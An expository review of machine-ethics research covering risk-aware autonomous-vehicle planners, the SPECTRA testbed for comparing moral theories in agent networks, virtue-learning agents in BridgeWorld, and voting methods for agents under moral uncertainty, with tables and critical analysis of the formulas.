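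Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his dissertation, repeats the comparison with different weights and adds planners that use a single principle. The figures are total harm across all simulated accidents, where one accident can add at most 1 per person:

| Planner | The car's occupants | All other road users | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
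|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cuts harm to other road users by 60 per cent, because a collision usually involves both sides. Replacing it with the ethical planner adds 0.51 to the occupants' harm and more than halves the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. But the harm to people in other vehicles (the difference between the two middle columns) rises from 3.16 to 4.23. The ethical planner therefore protects pedestrians and cyclists partly by shifting harm to people in other vehicles.

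Some of the single principles do not produce the results their names suggest. The equality planner protects pedestrians and cyclists best, but it raises the total by a third over the selfish planner because it can equalize risks by raising the lower ones. The maximin planner should protect the worst-off, yet it does more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner. A likely reason is that it ignores probability.

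The ethical planner's total harm score is 0.33 below the selfish planner's, which is less than one accident of the worst kind would add. The fall of 1.91 for pedestrians and cyclists is better evidence, though Geisslinger and colleagues note that there were few accidents. The harm scores are calculated estimates of injury, like the ones the planner minimises, so they can't be used to find errors in the injury model.

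The model's risk estimates probably contain several such errors. The model leaves out uncertainty about what the car's sensors detect and how precisely the car steers. At speeds where a serious injury is almost certain, $H$ is close to 1 and differs little between a fatal impact and one that a person might survive. The model also omits age by design, as ethics committees recommend, so a frail pedestrian and a healthy one get the same estimate for the same impact. Their actual risks therefore remain unequal when the planner equalises the estimates.

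### Weights from a survey

Geisslinger took the dissertation's weights from an online survey of 247 people. Each of nine questions offered two ways to divide risk between two strangers. In one, option A gives the first person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second person no risk. Option B gives the first a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 in both, so the Bayes principle is neutral, while equality favours B and maximin favours A.

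The average weights were 53.5 per cent for Bayes, 34.7 for maximin and 11.7 for equality. For 81 per cent of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. A mixture of the three principles therefore describes people's answers fairly well. But the averages don't establish a social consensus, because most participants were young men, most were German, and the weight on maximin varied over a range of about 85 percentage points.

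Weights for driving would be hard to derive even from a representative survey. The questions used probabilities such as 20 or 80 per cent, so the three costs differed by similar amounts between the options. On the road, collision probabilities are tiny, which shrinks the Bayes and equality costs but not the maximin cost. A weight of 35 per cent on maximin can therefore determine the planner's choice almost completely or hardly affect it, depending on $\gamma$. In the simulations it seems to have had very little effect, since the mixed planner's results are close to those of Bayes alone.

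### Risk as other road users face it

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner for estimating all risks from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may predict precisely where both vehicles will go and so estimate a low risk. The risk is high from the other driver's point of view, because that driver does not know the car is there.

Their own planner calculates both. An "egoistic" version minimises the risk to the car, as the car estimates it. An "altruistic" version minimises the risk that the car poses to others, given how well they can predict what it will do. A "collective" version minimises the average of the two. They ran 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions, with three levels of uncertainty about the car. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the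 risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put the car at significant risk for little further benefit to others.

In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its behavior well, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger one. At T-junctions, it tended to let approaching traffic pass, while the egoistic car turned in front of that traffic.

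These percentages measure the same risk costs that the planners minimise, and the other vehicles again did not react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that predict how others perceive a car are still at an early stage. They compared their planner with an egoistic version of it, so the results don't show whether it would outperform Geisslinger and colleagues' planner in the same traffic.

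The collective cost is also a utilitarian sum, so it would accept a large risk to one cyclist for a slightly larger total benefit to everyone else. A designer could instead apply a Gini function to the risks each person faces, which would keep the better estimates while giving more weight to the worst-off.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) judges trajectories by the reasons of the people involved, including drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and policymakers, who may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. This takes into account concerns that a single risk score leaves out, such as a cyclist's objection to a close but statistically safe pass.

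All the results for these planners come from simulations. In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced plans to test Geisslinger and colleagues' software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR. Road tests could show how accurately the software predicts where people will go, but serious injuries are too rare for a single test vehicle to show whether the planner distributes them fairly.

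## Moral theories compared in one simulation

Moral theories, like the driving planners, are hard to compare when researchers test each one in a different setting. If a rule-following agent does well in a hospital simulation and a utilitarian agent does badly in a warehouse, the setting may explain the difference. A fair test keeps the situation, the payoffs and the measure of success the same and changes only the theory.

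Chhabra, Sama and colleagues present SPECTRA, a testbed for comparing moral theories in one simulation, in *Evaluating Computational Models of Ethics for Autonomous Decision Making*. IIIT Bangalore's *Responsible Autonomy* page lists the paper as a journal article from August 2024. *Comparative Modeling of Ethical Constructs in Autonomous Decision Making*, a second manuscript by the same team, describes the same testbed and adds an example about healthcare workers.

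SPECTRA has utilitarian, deontic and virtue agents. A fourth kind, based on "computational transcendence", counts other agents' gains and losses as partly its own. Deshmukh and Srinivasa introduced that model in *Computational Transcendence* (2022) and later worked on SPECTRA.

### Forward or drop

The agents are nodes in a network. A sender passes a message to one of its neighbours, the intermediary, which either forwards it to the receiver or drops it. The intermediary loses $k$ points if it forwards the message and gains nothing in return. The sender gains $M$ points if the message is forwarded and loses $M$ if it is dropped, because the sender then has to send it again.

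| Intermediary's choice | Intermediary | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | $-k$ | $+M$ |
| Drop | 0 | $-M$ |

An intermediary that maximizes only its own points always drops the message, and if every agent does this, no message arrives. Chhabra and colleagues call this a "responsibility dilemma" and treat forwarding as the responsible choice. The SPECTRA manuscripts do not include values for $M$ and $k$, so the examples below use those of Deshmukh and Srinivasa, who set $M$ at 10 and $k$ at 1.

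Counting a dropped message as a loss to the sender, rather than as a missed gain, doubles the difference that delivery makes to the sender. Suppose forwarding a message subtracts 15 from the total and delivering it adds 10. If a dropped message counts as −10, forwarding changes the total by −5 and dropping changes it by −10, so forwarding is better. If a dropped message counts as 0, dropping is better. The same choice of baseline distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them.

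### The four rules

The utilitarian agent adds up everyone's points. Forwarding is worth $M - k$ and dropping is worth $-M$, so the agent forwards whenever $2M > k$, which is always true with the values above. It considers only the current message and ignores how its neighbours behave.

The transcended agent gives the sender's points a weight $g$ between 0 and 1. This weight is the agent's "elasticity", or willingness to identify with others, raised to the power of its "semantic distance" from that sender. The agent feels closer to a neighbour that brings it more benefit than cost. Its utilities are

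$$u(\text{forward}) = \frac{-K + gM}{1+g}, \qquad u(\text{drop}) = \frac{-gM}{1+g},$$

where $K = k + \delta\,(\text{past costs} - \text{past utility})$, so an agent that has lost points overall is more reluctant to forward.

The virtue agent has one virtue, reliability. It gains $v$ virtue points for forwarding a message and loses $v$ for dropping one. A fixed-size "bin" limits how many points the agent can hold, which is meant to represent Aristotle's golden mean between always forwarding and always dropping.

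The deontic agent forwards with probability $p$. It starts from a value that the designer sets, then repeatedly moves $p$ toward the share of its own messages that its neighbours have delivered:

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1 - r)\,p + r \times \frac{\text{messages delivered}}{\text{messages sent}},$$

where $r$ is the learning rate.

Rearranging the formulas makes the rules easier to compare:

| Agent | Forwards when | Setting that the designer varies |
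|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $2M > k$ | none |
| Transcended | $2gM > K$ | elasticity |
| Virtue | $v + \min(v, \text{room left in the bin}) > K$ | size of the bin |
| Deontic | a random draw falls below $p$ | starting value of $p$ |

At full strength, $g$ is 1 and the transcended agent's test becomes $2M > K$, which is the utilitarian test with an allowance for past losses. Chhabra and colleagues observe that the two agents behave alike at the highest setting, which the formulas make almost inevitable.

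The journal version has $+gM$ in the utility of dropping, where the second manuscript and the 2022 paper have a minus sign. With the plus sign, an agent with $g = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.01$ would drop every message until its past utility exceeded its past costs by more than 160 points. The simulated agents reportedly did the opposite, and the journal version's own description has the minus sign, so the plus is probably a misprint. Only the program code, which Chhabra and colleagues say is in a public repository, can show which formula the simulations used.

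The manuscripts also leave open how an agent chooses. Both convert the utilities into probabilities. In the journal version's algorithms, the agent then takes the more probable action, so the conversion has no effect. The second manuscript can be read to mean that the agent chooses at random with those probabilities. In that case, changing the units can make the agent look less ethical, even though the theory and the situation are the same. A utilitarian agent forwards almost every message when $M$ is 10 and $k$ is 1, but only 87 per cent if all the points are divided by ten.

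### Populations with a single theory

The main experiments used a random network of 100 agents that sent 1,000 messages in each round, or epoch. The deontic and transcended agents adjusted themselves over many epochs. When the network had settled, Chhabra and colleagues recorded one further epoch of 1,000 messages. They measured the senders' utility, the agents' costs, the number of burnouts and a responsibility score,

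$$\frac{f - d}{f + d},$$

where $f$ is the number of messages an agent forwards and $d$ the number it drops. The score runs from −1 for an agent that drops everything to 1 for an agent that forwards everything. An agent that forwards a share $p$ of its messages scores $2p - 1$.

For deontic agents, the score rose in a straight line with the starting value of $p$. A start of 0.2 gives −0.6 and a start of 0.9 gives 0.8. This follows from the rule. If every agent forwards 70 per cent of messages, about 70 per cent of each agent's own messages arrive, so no agent has a reason to change. Any starting value is therefore stable, and the score reflects the value the designer chose.

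For transcended agents, the score rose with elasticity and then levelled off. At a distance of 1, the agent's test is satisfied once elasticity exceeds 0.05. If the agent instead chooses at random, it forwards 27 per cent of messages at an elasticity of 0, 71 per cent at 0.1 and 96 per cent at 0.25, so raising elasticity further can add little. The score for virtue agents followed a similar curve as the bin grew, but levelled off at a lower value.

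Agents can also burn out. An agent whose costs exceed a threshold must skip a fixed number of messages while it recovers. Raising the threshold reduced burnouts and raised the responsibility score and the costs of all four kinds of agent. The utilitarian rule does not refer to the threshold, so the utilitarian agents' score can rise only if messages that reach a burnt-out agent count as dropped. The score therefore seems to treat an agent that cannot forward a message like one that chooses not to, although most moral theories excuse people from what they cannot do.

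### What adversaries do to a deontic agent

Chhabra and colleagues then replaced some of the agents with adversaries that forward only 5 per cent of messages. As the share of adversaries grew, the deontic agents became irresponsible, and their costs and burnouts fell because they forwarded fewer messages. The other kinds of agent hardly changed. The journal version calls virtue agents the most resilient, while the second manuscript says only that all three non-deontic kinds were largely resilient.

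The utilitarian agent could not have reacted, because its rule does not depend on its neighbours. Adversaries affect the virtue agent only through its past losses, which $\delta$ scales down. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $g = 0.25$, a transcended agent at a distance of 1 would have to lose 400 points overall before it stopped forwarding.

The deontic agent's decline also follows from its rule, as a short calculation that is not in either manuscript shows. Suppose that a share $a$ of the population are adversaries, that every sender meets an average mix of neighbours, that all deontic agents have the same $p$, that deliveries reflect current behaviour and that nobody burns out. The share of messages delivered is then $(1-a)p + 0.05a$, and the update becomes

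$$p_{\text{new}} = p - ra\,(p - 0.05).$$

If $p$ starts above 0.05, it falls toward 0.05 however few adversaries there are. Their number affects only how fast it falls. With 10 per cent adversaries and a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between $p$ and 0.05 shrinks by 1 per cent at each update, so agents that start at 0.9 are dropping more messages than they forward after about 70 updates. The limit is the same in an uneven network, as long as a chain of neighbours connects every deontic agent to some adversary.

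The speed matters because the simulation stops when the agents seem to have settled. In the journal version, this means that $p$ has risen by less than a set amount since the last update. A falling $p$ always meets this condition, so if the code matches the printed algorithm, the plots may show agents partway through their decline. A network with few adversaries could then look fairly healthy only because the simulation ended early.

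This agent does not seem deontological. Chhabra and colleagues base it on Kant's categorical imperative, under which people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Their example is lying, since nobody would believe anyone if everyone lied. The same argument applies to dropping messages, because a network in which everyone drops them is useless. A Kantian agent would therefore forward messages even if all its neighbours were adversaries.

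Chhabra and colleagues reply, in effect, that SPECTRA starts with no fixed rules, so the agent has to learn them from its surroundings. They add that in a settled network each agent can be seen as following a universal maxim. But a network where every agent drops every message is also settled, and Kant's test is meant to rule out such maxims.

Their own healthcare example supports the Kantian reading. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a healthcare worker can stay at home, where she and her family are safer, or go to the hospital and treat infected people. All four theories send her to the hospital:

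- The utilitarian worker goes because this saves more lives.
- The deontic worker goes because nobody would treat the sick if every worker stayed at home.
- The virtuous worker goes out of compassion and care.
- The transcended worker goes because she identifies with everyone's well-being.

If the deontic worker used SPECTRA's update rule, she would instead go to work about as often as her colleagues. With half of them at home, she would end up missing about half her shifts.

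Deshmukh and Srinivasa had already used almost the same rule under the name "reciprocity", in which agents observe how often their neighbours act responsibly and adopt similar rates. Their 2022 paper reports that transcendence does better than reciprocity. In SPECTRA, an agent that copies its neighbours represents deontology, so the poor result is better evidence against copying than against deontology.

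This is easy to correct in SPECTRA because a designer can add a new kind of agent by writing a forwarding rule and a test for when the agent has settled. A deontic agent with the fixed rule "always forward" would behave exactly like the utilitarian agent at the values above, so deontology would move from the lowest responsibility score to a tie with utilitarianism. The two agents would differ only if forwarding cost more than $2M$, in which case the utilitarian agent would stop forwarding while the deontic agent continued.

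### All four theories together

In the mixed experiment, 400 agents shared a network, with 100 of each kind. Chhabra and colleagues ran it 1,000 times with the agents in random positions, so that no theory benefited from a good position. The transcended agents had an elasticity of 0.25.

| Agent | Responsibility score | Burnouts | Utility as sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | highest | many | lowest |
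| Virtue | not the highest or the lowest | most | not the lowest |
| Transcended | high | fewest | high |
| Deontic | lowest | few | not the lowest |

According to the second manuscript, the transcended agents had the highest utility. Chhabra and colleagues warn that the pattern might change with other proportions of agents.

With random positions, utilitarians should do about as well as anyone else, although the table seems to show them exploited for their generosity and transcended agents benefiting from generosity without being exploited. A sender's utility depends on how other agents treat its messages, and three of the four rules treat every sender alike. Only transcended agents distinguish between senders, and they should feel close to utilitarians, who deliver their messages.

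The burnouts are also puzzling, because transcended agents forwarded more messages than deontic agents yet burned out less, even though every forwarded message has the same cost. In the 2022 model, a transcended intermediary records $gM$ points of "virtual" utility when it forwards a message. SPECTRA's code may have kept this practice and set the virtual points against costs, which would make transcended agents appear to have more utility and less fatigue than they did. The payoff table gives the intermediary no such points, so testing this explanation would also require checking the code.

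A rival testbed also seems to show a clear winner. *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* (2024) compares societies of utilitarians, altruists and egoists and reports that utilitarian societies have vastly better outcomes. It measures the success of the society as a whole, which is close to what the utilitarians were aiming for. SPECTRA's score similarly favours agents that forward as much as possible. A deontologist might instead measure how often an agent broke a duty, and someone concerned with fair shares might measure how badly off the worst-treated sender was.

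### An elastic sense of self

Deshmukh and Srinivasa believe transcendence removes the conflict between self-interest and morality. An agent that counts its neighbour's gains as its own does not need a separate moral rule, because helping the neighbour is already in its interest.

They first show this with the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

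A transcended player takes a weighted average of the two players' payoffs, with a weight of 1 on its own and $g$ on the other's. Deshmukh and Srinivasa assume that the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. At $g = 0$, defecting is then worth 5.5 on average and cooperating is worth 3. The two are worth the same at $g = 1/3$, and at $g = 1$ defecting is worth 3 and cooperating 5.5.

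The assumption of even odds hides a strange result. Take $g = 1/2$ and suppose that the player knows what the other will do:

| The other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 6 | 6.7 |
| Defects | 3.3 | 1 |

This player exploits cooperators and gives in to defectors. Any $g$ between 1/9 and 2/3 produces the same behavior. A partly transcended agent gives the other player's payoff enough weight to give up 1 point so that a defector gains 9, but not enough to forgo 4 points to spare a cooperator a loss of 6. This is a reasonable way to trade off the totals, but few people would call it responsible.

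Fully transcended agents avoid exploiting others but can still be exploited. When such an agent cooperates and the other player defects, its internal utility is 5, although its real payoff is 0. Deshmukh and Srinivasa describe it as feeling "gratified" by the other's success. As a remedy, they let agents increase their distance from neighbours that do them more harm than good.

They also let agents adjust their elasticity by comparing the utility they receive from others with the utility they give. But the published formula adds a multiple of

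$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{received} - \text{given})}},$$

which is always positive. Bad treatment slows the increase in elasticity but can never reverse it. Deshmukh and Srinivasa report that agents with low starting values ended up more transcended, and the formula allows no other direction.

A further limit is that the agents' objective can lead them to a choice their designers call irresponsible, as a three-player game shows. If all three players choose H, each gets 6. If two collude by choosing T, they get 10 each and the third gets 2. A player who chooses T alone gets 1 and the others get 6. Collusion has a larger total than everyone choosing H (22 against 18), but Deshmukh and Srinivasa call H the responsible choice because its Nash product is higher when everyone chooses it (216 against 200). Their agents maximise a weighted sum of the payoffs instead. An agent that weights all three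 players equally and knows that one other player has chosen T will therefore also choose T, since this raises the total from 13 to 22.

### The same learner with different rewards

SPECTRA gives each theory its own decision procedure, so the agents differ in how they learn as well as in what they value. Another way to compare theories is to keep one learning algorithm and change only the reward. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave learning agents moral rewards, and they later used the idea to fine-tune language models. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) cites the social dilemmas paper and studies cooperation between agents that cannot observe one another's rewards.

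Some invented rewards for the prisoner's dilemma above show why this comparison is clearer. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The duty reward subtracts 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, and the equality reward subtracts the difference between the two payoffs.

| Outcome for the agent | Own payoff | Utilitarian reward | Duty reward | Equality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
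| Both cooperate | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 10 | 10 | −5 | −10 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All three moral rewards favour cooperating with a cooperator. Against a defector, the utilitarian agent still cooperates, the duty-based agent is indifferent, and the equality agent defects. Two equality agents could defect against each other forever and both receive the maximum reward. All the agents use the same learning algorithm, so these differences come from the rewards. The designer has to decide whether "do not defect against a cooperator" is the right duty. A stricter duty never to defect would produce different behaviour.

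Results also depend on the choice of game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Some scenarios had no moral context, while others involved privacy protection, green production or contractual reporting. Some threatened the agent's survival. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. This may be because players can contribute partially in the public goods game but must choose between full cooperation and none in the prisoner's dilemma. SPECTRA also offers only two actions, so a ranking from its network might not hold in a game that allows partial cooperation.

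### Courage on a bridge

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) models virtue in more detail. Its agents have character traits that change with experience, whereas Svegliato and colleagues encoded virtue as a list of actions that exemplars had taken.

The agents live on the central island of BridgeWorld and cross bridges to four other islands to find food, which grows on only one of them at a time. On each trip an agent has a one in ten chance of falling into the water. Three traits, each between −1 and 1, determine how it treats others:

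- courage, between cowardice and recklessness, decides whether it tries to rescue someone who has fallen in;
- generosity, between selfishness and selflessness, decides whether it gives food to a beggar;
- honesty, between deceit and truthfulness, decides whether it tells others where the food is.

After each response, the agent strengthens or weakens the relevant trait according to a "eudaimonic" reward, named after Aristotle's word for flourishing. Selfish agents gain when they keep their food and stay out of the water. Praise-and-blame agents gain when others approve of them. A third kind combines selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents can also copy the traits of an exemplar, an agent with the same kind of reward and a higher total. When an agent dies, a new one usually inherits the average of two other agents' traits.

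Each run had 100 agents and lasted 1,000 days, and Stenseke repeated each condition ten times:

| Reward | Death rate | Death rate with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (inheritance only) | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless combined | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The figures appear to be deaths per day divided by five. About ten agents fall in each day and selfish agents rescue nobody, so their true death rate must be at least ten a day.

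Praise helped surprisingly little. The average with praise and blame was only 0.23 below that of agents with no learning, whose results varied by about 0.5 between runs. Stenseke explains that praise encourages reckless self-sacrifice in a dangerous world, and simple arithmetic supports his explanation. For each fall, BridgeWorld draws a stream level between −1 and 1, and an agent tries to save the victim if its courage is above that level. A higher level makes the attempt more likely to fail, and a failed attempt kills both agents.

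Suppose every level is equally likely, someone else is on the bridge and all agents are equally brave. If nobody attempts a rescue, each fall causes one death. If somebody always attempts one, half the attempts fail and each failure kills two, so the average is still one death per fall. At a courage of 0, agents attempt only the easier half of the rescues. These fail a quarter of the time, so the average drops to 0.75 deaths per fall.

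The best courage is therefore exactly in the middle, where Aristotle would put it, but this is a result of the designer's choices. If a failed rescue killed only the agent already in the water, an attempt could never make things worse, and the best courage would be 1, which BridgeWorld calls recklessness. The simulation shows that agents can learn a balanced trait from the right reward, but it cannot show that courage is a mean between two extremes, because that was an assumption of the model.

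The effect of copying exemplars, the more successful agents, depends heavily on the reward. Copying them raised the death rate among selfish agents by a third, because the exemplars were better at being selfish. Stenseke acknowledges that such agents are virtuous only in the sense that they maximise an unsuitable idea of flourishing.

This invites the objection, which Stenseke anticipates, that the model is consequentialism in disguise. He replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces its actions. But this is true of almost any reinforcement-learning agent, including one trained on a purely utilitarian reward, since the reward shapes the policy during training and the policy then determines the actions. The reply identifies something important to virtue ethics but doesn't show that these agents have more of it than others do. Stenseke does not claim that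 virtue ethics is superior, and he favours a hybrid of the main theories.

He also recognises that the death rate is a crude utilitarian measure that leaves out equality, freedom and justice. For example, telling the truth about the food in BridgeWorld helps the listener and does not harm the speaker, so the model cannot represent too much honesty, although the scale treats truthfulness as an excess.

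### Does the virtue agent have a virtue?

Ghasemi and Crowley do not discuss SPECTRA, but their two tests for a lasting disposition, the "partner swap" and the "incentive flip", are easy to apply to its virtue agent.

The adversary experiment swaps the agent's partner and checks whether the agent's behaviour stays stable. The virtue agent passed, but so would the utilitarian agent or a machine that forwards everything without representing ethics. Stable behaviour may be necessary for virtue, but it is too easy to achieve to be sufficient.

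An incentive flip is harder for the virtue agent. It always forwards when the cost $K$ is less than $v$, even with a full bin, and never forwards when $K$ is more than $2v$, so the bin affects its choice only between these values. With $v = 1$ and $K = 1.5$, for example, the agent fills its bin and then alternates between dropping and forwarding, which gives it a long-run responsibility score of zero.

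The virtue agent is a poor model of the golden mean. Aristotle's mean is the right response to a situation, so a reliable person might forward every urgent message and refuse a pointless one. The agent drops every second message, whatever it is. Being reliable means that someone else can depend on you, but the agent's rule has no term for the sender's gain or loss. In effect, the agent collects virtue points until it would have to give up too much to get more.

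The virtue agent's reasons are a further problem. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) follows Aristotle in defining virtue as a trait that leads someone to do the right thing in the right situation for the right reasons. It therefore calls for virtuous agents to be interpretable, so that people can examine why an agent acted. SPECTRA's agents are easy to interpret because a few lines of code contain all their reasons for acting. In that code, the virtue agent forwards messages for points. The transcended agent responds to what happens to the sender, so it may be closer to having the right reason than the virtue agent.

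Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues propose training agents on role-playing games where the moral problem emerges gradually. In *Papers, Please*, the player is an immigration officer whose salary supports a family. The work is routine for about thirty entrants. Then a spy asks to enter to overthrow a corrupt government. Letting the spy in has no immediate consequences but affects how the game ends. The officer also has to decide whether to take bribes or bend the rules for people in need.

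Such a game would test conflicts between virtues, which the simpler worlds leave out. SPECTRA's agent has only one virtue, and BridgeWorld links each kind of situation to a single trait. An officer who breaks the rules to help a desperate family is being fair to them but disloyal to the state, and she may lose the pay that feeds her own children.

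## Agents unsure which moral theory is right

The agents in SPECTRA and BridgeWorld each follow one moral theory, so their designers had to choose one. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and so do the people affected by an agent's decisions. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) describes a "chocobot" whose obese owner, who is feeling low, asks for another batch of muffins. An egoist robot would bake them to satisfy its owner, while a utilitarian robot would refuse because of the health costs to society. Whichever theory the manufacturer installs, the robot will act against the views of people who hold the other.

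Rautenbach and Keet propose storing several theories in a standard format so that an agent can switch between them, but someone must still choose the theory for each decision. In one of their cases, a runaway train will kill five people unless an automatic system diverts it, which would kill one worker. The system reasons on behalf of the train company. Utilitarianism favours diverting the train, and so does egoism, because one death would bring the company less bad publicity than five. Kantianism and divine command theory favour leaving it alone, so a simple vote among the four theories is tied.

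To combine moral theories, a designer can give each one a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credences must add up to 1. Some researchers instead give each theory a number equal to the share of a population that holds it. The arithmetic is the same, but the two numbers can differ widely because an unpopular theory may have good arguments behind it.

### Adding up the theories' values

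MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call the value that a theory assigns to an act its choiceworthiness. The most direct rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted sum

$$EC(a) = \sum_i C_i W_i(a),$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $W_i(a)$ is that theory's value for act $a$.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that values act A at 1 and act B at 0, and a credence of 0.4 in a theory that values A at 0 and B at 1. If the agent weights each value by its credence, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so it chooses A. Stating the second theory in units half as large would not change the theory, but it would raise its value for B to 2. B would then score 0.8, and the agent would choose B.

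The rule therefore requires that differences between the numbers within each theory be meaningful. Like the sum of Carol's and Dan's utilities, it needs a common unit but not a common zero. A common unit is even harder to find between a theory that counts deaths and one that counts broken duties than between two patients' utilities.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) shows the problem in a small gridworld. A trolley is heading for $X$ people, and the agent can divert it toward one bystander by reaching a switch in time. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology here counts only harm that the agent causes.

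| | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | $-X$ |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology in smaller units | −10 | 0 |

The middle and bottom rows express the same preferences, but the designer's choice between them affects the agent's decision. With five people on the track, the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 20 per cent if the designer uses the middle row, but only above 71 per cent with the bottom row.

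According to MacAskill and colleagues, the correct decision rule depends on what information the moral theories provide. They use expected choiceworthiness when the theories have comparable units. When the theories have units that can't be compared, they propose "variance voting", which rescales each theory so that its values have the same spread across the options. Theories that only rank acts need another method, discussed below.

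### Two ways to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman start from a principle of "proportional say", under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sketched a similar idea in 2009, an imaginary parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, so even a theory with 51 per cent of the seats has a reason to bargain.

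In Nash voting, the first of Ecoffet and Lehman's training methods, each theory has its own neural network and an equal budget of votes for the whole episode. At every step, each network submits a positive or negative number for each available action. The agent multiplies each number by its credence in that network's theory, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The size of each vote is subtracted from the network's budget. The networks train against one another, and each is trained to maximise its own theory's choiceworthiness. Ideally, training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no network could do better by changing only its own votes.

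Variance voting removes the tactics. Each theory submits an honest estimate, $Q_i(s,a)$, of the total choiceworthiness that will follow from action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then picks the action that maximises

$$\sum_i C_i\, \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i(s)$ is theory $i$'s average over the actions in that state, and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance across actions, averaged over the states that the agent meets.

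Each theory's estimate of an action's value has to assume that the agent will keep following the compromise between theories, not that theory's preferred plan. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this with a trolley problem in which the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but must first lie to the guard protecting him. When the networks used ordinary Q-learning, utilitarianism's estimate for lying wrongly assumed that the push would follow. The agent often lied but then did not push, because deontology outvoted utilitarianism at that step. Both theories rate that outcome below some available alternative, since the lie saved nobody. Correcting the estimate almost eliminated these pointless lies.

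### What the agents did

| Gridworld | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| One trolley | The theory with more credence wins, whatever $X$ is | More willing to divert as $X$ grows |
| Two trolleys in a row, one budget | Some response to $X$ at the first trolley | – |
| A compromise is available | Almost never takes it | Takes it when the credences are fairly close |
| An added "doomsday" action | No effect | Does nothing in many cases where it would have diverted |

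Under Nash voting, saving votes has no benefit when there is only one decision, so each theory casts all its votes for its preferred action. Saving votes becomes worthwhile when a second trolley is coming and nobody knows how many people it threatens.

In the compromise case, the agent can push the large man, divert the trolley toward two people or do nothing. With $X = 6$, and with the values rescaled for this choice alone, variance voting works as follows:

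| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −2 | −6 |
| Deontological value | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian vote | 0.93 | 0.46 | −1.39 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Average at equal credences | −0.22 | **0.43** | −0.20 |

Diverting wins for any credence in utilitarianism between about 24 and 79 per cent, although neither theory ranks it first. Under Nash voting, the theory with slightly more credence can outvote the other, so the agent takes the option that theory ranks first. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained each network without information about which theory it would face, Nash voting sometimes led to the compromise of diverting. This supports their view that tactical voting causes the failure to compromise.

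Ecoffet and Lehman expected no method to be perfect. Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, shows that a deterministic voting system cannot have all of three properties: no single voter dictates the result, the system never picks an option when everyone prefers another (the Pareto property), and adding a losing option never changes which of the others wins. Variance voting has the Pareto property, which they prove for an agent whose training has settled, but lacks the third property. They think, but do not prove, that Nash voting has the third property and lacks the Pareto property.

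An agent can avoid the theorem by choosing a theory at random at each step, with probability equal to its credence in that theory, but this method has a worse fault. If the agent has a credence of 0.1 per cent in a theory that favours shutting down the internet permanently, and it is able to do this at any step, it will almost certainly do it eventually.

The evidence for these patterns is thin because Ecoffet and Lehman used only one training run for each variant. Several Nash runs never settled down, and for those they chose the plot that looked most representative to them. The patterns are still believable because they follow from the voting rules.

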